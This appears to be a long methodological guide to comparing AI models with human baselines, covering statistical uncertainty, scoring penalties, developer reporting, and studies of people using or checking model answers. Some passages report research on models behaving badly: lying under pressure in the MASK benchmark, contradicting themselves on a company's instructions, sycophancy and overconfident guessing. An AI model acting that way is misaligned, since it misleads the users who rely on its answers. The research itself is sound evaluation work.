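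The TruthfulQA student gave 235 true answers out of 250, or 94%. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 250), or 1.5 points, which gives an interval of 91% to 97%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives about 90% to 96%.

That is the uncertainty about how this one student would do on similar questions. It doesn't cover differences between students, and another student might well have scored 85%.

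Intervals are wider on smaller tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right isn't clearly better.

#### Twelve people against one model

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once each and gets 71% right. Twelve people each answer 50 of the questions, so three people answer each question. They get 62% of their 600 answers right, which is 9 percentage points below the model.

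If all the answers are independent, the model's standard error is 3.2 points and the people's is 2.0. The standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 2.0²), or 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 7.4, so the interval for the model's lead is 1.6 to 16.4 points, and the model seems to have won.

But the 600 answers came from only twelve people, and a different twelve might have done better or worse. If people's true ability varies with a standard deviation of 12 points, sampling twelve people adds a third source of error, with a standard error of 12 ÷ √12, or 3.5 points. The standard error of the gap becomes √(3.2² + 2.0² + 3.5²), or 5.1 points, and the interval widens to about −1 to 19, which no longer rules out a tie.

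Recruiting more people narrows the interval more than asking the same people for more answers:

| Study | Total human answers | Interval for the model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, 50 answers each | 600 | −1.0 to 19.0 |
| 12 people, 100 answers each | 1,200 | −0.7 to 18.7 |
| 24 people, 25 answers each | 600 | 0.2 to 17.8 |

#### What the simple calculation leaves out

These figures assume that the people are a random sample of the group the claim is about and that the questions are a random sample of their kind. They also assume that the builder knows how much people differ. With only twelve people, that spread is uncertain, so a multiplier of about 2.2 would be safer than 1.96 and would make the interval about −2 to 20.

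The calculation also ignores that people and the model answered the same questions, which has two opposite effects. Three people who attempt the same hard question tend to all miss it, so their answers provide less information than answers to three unrelated questions. If a third of the variation in people's answers comes from question difficulty, the standard error of their average score, before allowing for differences in ability, is 2.6 points instead of 2.0. But an unusually hard set of questions lowers both people's and the model's scores, so the gap changes less than either score does. In this example, a correlation of 0.2 between people's and the model's scores on each question would be enough to cancel the increase.

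A paired analysis accounts for both effects. For each question, the builder subtracts the share of people who got it right from the model's score, then calculates the standard error from the 200 differences. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models, and it also works for comparing a model with people. However, it doesn't account for differences between people.

A mixed-effects model includes those as well. It estimates how much scores vary from person to person and from question to question, and takes both into account when estimating the gap. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI assistants of different sizes, used this formula:

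score ~ model_size + (1 | participant) + (1 | question)

The terms in brackets give each participant and each question its own average. For a human baseline, the builder would replace model_size with a label for whether a person or the model answered. The participant term should apply only to the people, because the claim is about one particular model and a whole population of people. Radiology has the same problem when doctors read the same scans, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treats both readers and cases as random samples.

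Mixed models make extra assumptions, for example that scores vary by a similar amount in every group of related questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking the result against that of a simpler formula.

The builder should also say which questions the interval covers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the exact questions but not on the wider set. Most claims about people and models concern the wider set, so they need the interval for that set, which is wider.

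Published confidence intervals are often too narrow. Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The correct errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Accuracy over all questions treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. For someone who will act on the answer, a wrong one is usually worse. A simple way to include this is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer:

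| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Declined | 20% | 0% |
| **Score if a wrong answer costs nothing** | 70 | 80 |
| **Score if it costs one point** | 60 | 60 |
| **Score if it costs three points** | 40 | 20 |

The model can win, tie or lose on the same answers, depending on the penalty for wrong answers. The two sides tie when the penalty equals the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. Here both differences are 10 points, so they tie at a penalty of one.

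PaperQA2 and the nine biologists tie at a much smaller penalty for wrong answers. The biologists got 1.7 more questions right per hundred but about 12.5 more wrong, so PaperQA2 leads if each wrong answer loses more than about a seventh of a point. This comparison makes PaperQA2 look better than it should, though, because the biologists' pay gave them no reason to avoid guessing.

Participants therefore need to know the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one and 75% for a penalty of three. A person who expects no penalty should answer everything, since even a random guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. A penalty of a third of a point would reduce that average to zero.

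The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, while a wrong drug dose could warrant a penalty far above three points. Builders should choose a main penalty before testing, so that they can't pick one that favors the winner they want. They should also publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own penalties.

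### What developers report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has two levels of compliance for each item in a developer's report on a model. Its rules for human baselines would suit most search tests too:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| **Scores** | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the model's test |
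| **Conditions** | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated people, and the time a typical question took |

All of this has to appear in the developer's own report, even if the benchmark's original paper already includes it. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest description of a very poor baseline.

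*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly. The best-reported test met 11 of 20 criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three reports came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

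All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it but no confidence intervals for their models, while Google gave intervals but no human scores. So none of the three reports had everything a reader would need to judge the gap between the models and people.

The test's two answer formats are also easy to mix up. OpenAI asked o3 to pick one correct option per question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The experts' score of about 22% also comes from the harder version, so o3's lead over them is about 22 points. Using o3's 59% instead would inflate the lead to about 37 points.

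Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, which had left them out. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on three others. But the experts' virology scores came from a harder version of the test than the one Gemini took, which Reed and colleagues disclosed in a caption.

Benchmark builders leave out even more than these developers did. *HumanVQA* audited 101 image-question benchmarks, 49 of which had a human baseline. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit, and 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken part. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the original studies were careless.

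The same researchers then tested how much such details matter. They showed people images either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question before or after the image. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people who glimpsed the image briefly and saw the question afterwards, but only six outscored people who read the question first and took their time. A two-minute cap on web searches can have a similar effect.

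### A one-page checklist

The entries on the right describe an invented study with the same scores as the twelve-person example.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model answers more consumer-law questions correctly than office workers who search the web |
| **People** | 12 US office workers without legal training, from an online panel; we excluded two others who failed attention checks |
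| **Time budget** | Up to 15 minutes per question; the median was 6 |
| **Pay** | $25 an hour, plus $1 for each right answer and minus $1 for each wrong one |
| **People's search tools** | AI-free search: Google with AI Overviews hidden and chatbots blocked, on supervised computers |
| **Model's tools and settings** | Exact model version, default settings, no search |
| **Dates** | People: 2–13 November 2026; model: 16 November 2026 |
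| **Questions** | 200, chosen at random from 1,000 enquiries to an advice line before anyone answered |
| **Leaks** | We searched for the exact wording of every question and found no copies |
| **Answer key** | A second lawyer checked 50 answers at random and agreed with 49 |
| **Answer format** | One sentence, for people and the model alike |
| **Marking** | Two graders who didn't know who wrote each answer; they agreed on 94%, and a third settled the rest |
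| **Abstention** | Right answers score 1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0; people and the model knew this beforehand |
| **Combining answers** | Average of three people per question; one try per question for the model |
| **People's results** | 62% right, 20% wrong, 18% declined; score 42 |
| **Model's results** | 71% right, 26% wrong, 3% declined; score 45 |
| **Uncertainty** | The model's lead in right answers is 9 points (95% interval −1 to 19), allowing for differences between people |
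| **Known differences** | People could search and the model couldn't |
| **Funding** | The model's developer paid for the study but had no say in the questions or marking |
| **Conclusion** | The model got more answers right than these 12 people, but the study can't rule out a tie with office workers in general |

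## What a model's win says about its reliability

A model that answers more questions correctly than non-experts who search the web may still be too unreliable to depend on where a wrong answer does harm, such as when choosing a medicine or deciding whether a contract is binding. Even a well-run study that compares the two measures only which was right more often. Someone who depends on the model also needs to know how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

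### The case for relying on the winner

Most people with a question about a rash or a tenancy agreement will do a cursory search that evening rather than see a doctor or a lawyer. If they find the right answer 70% of the time and the model gives it 85% of the time, switching to the model halves their errors, from 30 per 100 questions to 15. Telling them to avoid the model because it makes mistakes would then leave them relying on search and making more errors.

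If a model beats people who use a search engine, that justifies using it instead of a cursory search for the kinds of people and questions in the study. It doesn't justify using the model for decisions that people now take to an expert, or dropping other precautions. Someone who finds a drug dose on a website may still ask a pharmacist. If the model's win persuades them not to, they have replaced a search and a pharmacist with a model alone, and the study didn't compare those two options.

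The size of the win can also distract from the model's score. A model that scores 55% when people score 40% wins by a wide margin, but it still gets almost half the questions wrong.

### How many clean answers rule out a rare error

A model can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm. In this invented example, each side answers the same 10,000 questions:

| | People with search | Model |
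|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously harmful answers among them | 5 | 20 |

On a random sample of 500 of these questions, the model would give about 50 wrong answers and the people about 100, so the model's lead would be clear. But the model would give only one seriously harmful answer on average, and none in 37% of such samples. A test of a few hundred questions therefore can't show which side gives seriously harmful answers less often.

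A test in which a model makes no harmful errors can only put an upper bound on its true rate of such errors. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Questions without a harmful error | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful errors this allows per million answers |
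|---|---|---|
| 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single harmful error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 1,000 questions with one such error allow a rate of almost 0.5%.

Only questions that could produce the harmful error count towards n. If a 200-question test includes ten about drug doses and the model gets all ten right, its error rate on doses could still be as high as 26%. A builder who cares about doses should write several hundred questions about them instead of relying on the few in a random sample. The answer key also has to be very accurate, since a key with mistakes in 1% of its answers can't confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

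No search-assisted human baseline meets this standard either, which is a fair reason not to demand 30,000 clean answers before anyone uses a model in place of a cursory search. But it also means nobody knows how often the model or the people make serious errors, and a higher average score doesn't show which of them makes fewer.

### Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

A model does less damage when it declines to answer questions it would get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

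One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The test's main measure of guessing, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

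If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The measure leaves out the questions the model got right, so a 25% rate doesn't mean that 25% of its answers are false.

In fall 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's two November models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for accuracy on its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

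The published scores are enough to estimate what four of these models did with 100 typical questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Chance that a definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

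The last column leaves out partly correct answers, and rounding makes all the estimates approximate. Fable gives far more right answers than Argon, but its definite answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. If a comparison with people reported only accuracy, it would put Argon last and hide its main strength. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, and Carbon would overtake Fable at a penalty of roughly three points.

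A model's guessing can change a lot while its knowledge changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A user who trusts one version's answers therefore can't assume that the next version will be equally cautious.

People who search may be no better at this. In BearCubs, they gave a wrong answer to 14 of the 17 questions they failed, which is 82% by the same formula. The figure for the nine biologists who competed with PaperQA2 is about 75%. Those questions were different, though, and nobody had told the people that a wrong answer was worse than no answer.

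The test is also a limited guide to everyday use, because its builders checked that the questions were difficult for leading models, and a model that can search will have fewer gaps in its knowledge. The results still show that some of the most knowledgeable models often guess when told not to.

### When both sides read the same pages

A search can make people more confident in something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which US adults judged popular news articles. In the first, participants saw articles less than 48 hours old, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging them. The most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers on each article served as the answer key.

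Encouraging people to search raised by 5.7 percentage points (19% in relative terms) the share who rated a false or misleading article as true. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way. The effect was about the same size when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later.

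The likely cause is what Aslett and colleagues call a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned at least one unreliable news site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. When participants pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

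Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with unreliable results causing the increase, but does not prove it, because people's choice of search terms affected which results they got.

Searching can also help people judge correctly. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, it raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching for more information. In Levine and Mehrotra's medical study, more diagnoses changed from wrong to right after a search than from right to wrong. Whether searching helps probably depends on what the web offers on the question. Aslett and colleagues' experiments predate Google's AI Overviews, so their figures may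 not hold for a search today.

Data voids can mislead models too. A model with a search tool may search for an unusual phrase from the question and find the same pages that misled the people. A model without search may have learned the false claim from those pages in training. If the test builder also relied on those pages, the answer key will contain the false claim, and answers that repeat it will count as correct.

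Comparing scores doesn't show whether a model and people make the same mistakes. If a model is right on 90% of questions and people with search are right on 80%, the model wins by 10 points whether or not their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 2% of questions, so when they agree, they are wrong less than 3% of the time. But if people miss every question the model misses and give the same wrong answers, the two agree on 90% of questions and are wrong on 11% of those, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

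Builders can check for this by publishing how often the model and the people gave the same wrong answer. They can also include questions about recent false claims, with answers from specialists who didn't rely on a web search.

### Beyond short factual questions

Many of the questions people might rely on a model to answer require a judgement or a summary of conflicting evidence. High scores on short factual questions don't guarantee that a model can provide either.

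Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict the rating that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had given each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

The study used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings and runs from 0 to 1. Each rating's F1 combines precision (how often the model was right when it chose that rating) and recall (the share of claims with that rating that it identified). Answering from memory, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common.

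Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search moderately helped OpenAI's models, but Google's models had trouble finding useful pages. Nearly 99% of the sources that the models cited were generally credible, so unreliable sources were not the main problem. However, most of the claims were old, which had left time for good sources to be published.

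The best setup reached 0.90, up from 0.27, when the researchers gave the model relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those articles explain the ratings that the model had to predict, so the result shows that a model can use a professional's verdict when it has one, but not that it could reach the verdict itself. A person with a search engine could find the same articles, and so might also do well after a cursory search.

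The scores are low partly because of the rating scale. A model that rates a "Half True" claim "Mostly True" gets no credit, though few users would be badly misled. Newer models may score higher.

Health evidence is a harder test because a complete answer contains many facts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) collected 9,210 questions from systematic reviews, in which experts gather and weigh all the studies on a topic. An automated system splits the experts' conclusions and the models' answers into individual facts and compares them. The researchers restricted what the models could do on the web to stop them from finding leaked answers.

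Under those conditions, the best of eight leading models and research agents had a factual F1 of 0.337. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so an answer in which every statement was right would still score about 0.337 if it included only a fifth of the experts' facts, and an answer with many false statements could get the same score. The result therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the best system wrote was false. Leaving out a serious side effect can be as dangerous for a patient as getting one wrong.

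All the models scored lower under the restrictions, so leaked answers had probably inflated their unrestricted scores. Jung and colleagues also examined products people already use, including Google's AI Overviews and the medical search tool OpenEvidence. These often gave incomplete conclusions and sometimes contradicted the experts, even when the right answer was available online.

A non-expert with an hour and a search engine might well score below the model's 0.337. The model would then win the comparison, but its summary would still be a poor basis for choosing a treatment.

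### Truthfulness scores and general ability

Developers sometimes present a high score on a truthfulness test as evidence that a model is safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests measure anything beyond general ability. It uses the word "safetywashing" for misrepresenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

One study gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. The study then measured how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each safety test, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

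| Test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| GPQA | 77.7% |
| Calibration, by one common measure | 20.1% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on a single knowledge test, not with the combined ability score. The more capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated a user's preferred answer back to them. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, so TruthfulQA scores were almost as closely correlated with general ability in these models as scores on the two mathematics exams are with each other.

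This is no criticism of TruthfulQA for someone who only wants fewer factual mistakes, because more capable models do tend to make fewer. It is a problem when a developer counts the score as separate evidence that the model is well calibrated or won't flatter its users.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited tests of how safely AI agents behave and compared models from the same organisation. The correlation between ability and safety averaged −0.14 for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests such as GPQA had different safety scores. So the newer safety tests don't simply reproduce the ability ranking, whereas TruthfulQA largely did in 2024.

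Neither result supports inferring safety from a win. When safety scores track ability, they add little to what the knowledge test already showed, and when they don't, the knowledge test can't predict them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adds that safety tests with the same label often rank models differently, possibly because a word such as "safety" covers several separate qualities. A builder should therefore test the specific behaviour that matters for the intended use.

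Greater ability can also create new dangers. GPT-5 would easily beat GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a knowledge test. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 could be judged less safe, because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

### Accuracy and honesty

Comparisons with people who may use a search engine measure only the accuracy of a model's answers, not their honesty. An answer is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that has learned a myth as fact and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. A model that gives the right answer in one conversation and denies it in another because a company told it to is dishonest.

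*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK first uses questions to find out what a model takes to be true. It then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether the model contradicts itself. Its more than 1,500 examples apply this pressure in several ways. Some request invented statistics, and others test whether the model will defend a falsehood it has already told.

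Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness tests but still lied fairly often under pressure. Current models may behave differently, but a higher accuracy score wouldn't show it.

A model that contradicts itself under instructions has the same effect on the user even if it is only playing a role, and it is debatable whether models have beliefs at all. Suppose a model answers 95% of neutral questions about a company's products correctly, and the company then uses it as a sales assistant and tells it to play down faults. If it contradicts its earlier answers on a fifth of the questions, its accuracy falls to about 76%, although its knowledge is unchanged. A baseline study would have reported the 95%, because it asks neutral questions without such instructions.

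People who look up a product for themselves have little reason to deceive themselves about it, though the pages they find may be advertisements. A chatbot, however, may have instructions from a company that profits from the sale. To test whether such instructions make the model less accurate, a builder can ask it each question twice, once neutrally and once with the instructions it will be given in actual use, and count how often a right answer turns into a wrong one.

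## What the comparison says about people who use or check the model

Mike Caulfield, who works on teaching people to judge online information, objects to a common argument against chatbots: someone asked one a question, it made a mistake, and so nobody should use it. That compares the model with a perfect answer, although people who search often end up with wrong answers too. Caulfield would instead take two people of similar ability, let one search and the other ask a model, and test what each understands afterwards. He says he doesn't know which would do better. (He also discloses occasional paid consulting for Google, which offers both kinds of tool.)

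Most of the baselines described so far compare a model working alone with a person who searches. Caulfield compares a person using a model with a person using search, as in an uplift study. The two kinds of comparison can give very different results, because a person using a model has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

Suppose people get 70% of a test right with search, and the model alone gets 85%. If the model's users accept 90% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones, they score 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 79.5%. They beat people using search by 9.5 points, while the model alone beats them by 15. If the users also leave out details that the model needs, and its accuracy falls to 70%, they score 69%, one point below people using search.

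The second comparison is more relevant to most of a model's benefits and most of its misuse, because a person still has to use the answers. A patient with a chatbot has to describe the symptoms and act on the advice, and a criminal has to carry out the plan. The model's score alone matters more when software acts on its answers before anyone reads them.

### Shopping with a model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people in the US to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. A randomly chosen group used a search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The tool answered in sentences and couldn't search the web.

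The first four tasks compared popular vehicles. The fifth included a Toyota whose cargo space the model often got wrong, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down.

| | Search engine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right on the four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the task that misled the model | 93% | 47% |

The 3-point difference on the easy tasks was not statistically significant. If the true difference is 3 points, people with the model would be less accurate overall, though still faster, once more than about 6% of their tasks were like the fifth one.

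On the fifth task, 30 of the 51 people with the model sent it a single query. Of these, 23 got a wrong reply, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question unchanged, while the seven who got a correct reply had tended to reword it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong reply checked it. People with the model rated it as reliable as the other group rated their own tool.

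In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make people more careful. They split 120 people into three groups and gave them a similar tool. For two of the groups, the tool coloured a measurement red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One of those groups also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the misleading task, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the improvement came from people who noticed the red and asked again.

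Highlighting can help only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. The researchers arranged this by supplying the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task. In ordinary use, a model's confidence may be high for some of its errors, and the colours would then make those errors more convincing. Both experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier, which made mistakes that current models would probably avoid.

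### Working out what is wrong with a patient

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named possible causes, and decided what kind of care the patient needed. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they preferred.

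| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points more often than the people using them, so testing only the models would have badly overstated how well their users did.

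The models working alone received the whole case description, while participants had to decide which details to pass on and often left out important ones. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person didn't include it in their answer. Better medical knowledge wouldn't fix either problem, though a model that asked more questions might. The models date from 2024, so the trial doesn't show how people would do with current ones.

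### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which together served as a safe stand-in for the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The judges didn't know who had used a model.

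The researchers blocked the control group's access to models, including AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI tools occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

Four of the 77 people with models finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change a result like this. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher rate, at 7.8%.

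Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed the step in 21 cases. They combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that having a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

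### Why models helped more at a desk

In the desk-based biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% when they had access to language models. The laboratory trial used models from the same period, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because the actual rates were so low, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a starting success rate of 5%, the desk study's confidence interval corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval, which ends at 2.62. Low statistical power could easily have hidden a moderate benefit, but probably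 not one as large as the desk study's.

The tasks also required different things from the person. A model can supply the full answer to a written test, but in a laboratory someone has to handle the equipment and notice when a sample looks unhealthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

Asking for help was also harder in the laboratory than on a written test. A novice can copy a test question, which an expert has written in the right technical terms, into a chatbot, but a beginner whose experiment has failed must first work out what to ask. About 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown the problem better than a description. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had similar difficulty describing symptoms.

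Practice might help, but there is little evidence that it does. All the laboratory participants had four hours of training in using models, and those who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

A claim about how a model helps people therefore has to name the task and the users. Models may still be useful to beginners despite the laboratory result, but the desk result isn't evidence that they can turn a beginner into a laboratory scientist. Both results are for mid-2025 models, and researchers would need to repeat the trials to learn what the much stronger models of late 2026 add.

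### Is checking easier than finding?

People also need to check models' answers, including answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. GPQA's non-experts, for example, mostly failed to find the right answers with a search engine. If a model gave them an answer and its reasons, could they tell whether the answer was right?

People with a search engine could probably check a model's answer even when they could not have found it themselves. In the *Cheater's Bowl* question about Getúlio Vargas, working out who lost a presidential election in 1930 and seized power later that year takes some knowledge or luck, but anyone who is given the name can open a biography and confirm both facts in a minute. SAFE, the automated fact checker, also relies on checking being easier than finding when it searches for one stated fact at a time.

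Psychologists have long distinguished recalling a name from recognising it in a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates this to language models, which are often better at verifying an answer than at producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems step by step. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right.

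That comparison sets a low bar, though. If 80% of a model's steps are right, a checker who approves every step without reading it will be correct 80% of the time. Models that score higher than this caught some errors, but may have missed most of them. Their scores are also weak evidence of how well people would check the steps, since people may lack the knowledge that the model used.

The opposing argument is that a quick check misses many errors. Suppose a model's answer to a legal question contains ten statements, one of which leaves out an exception that reverses the conclusion. Someone who checks five of them at random has an even chance of missing the faulty one, in which case all five will check out even though the answer is wrong. If they do look up the faulty statement, they may find a page that gives the general rule without the exception. To notice the omission, they would need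 to know that such exceptions exist.

### Twenty minutes to check an answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest tests of this question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list, written by the model, of points to look into.

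| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| People who saw the answer and searched | 74% |
| People who also had the model's research suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people who searched without seeing the answer | 73% |

The checkers' overall accuracy was 74%, slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer. That figure doesn't show how many errors they caught, but if they accepted 90% of the right answers, they caught only about a quarter of the wrong ones.

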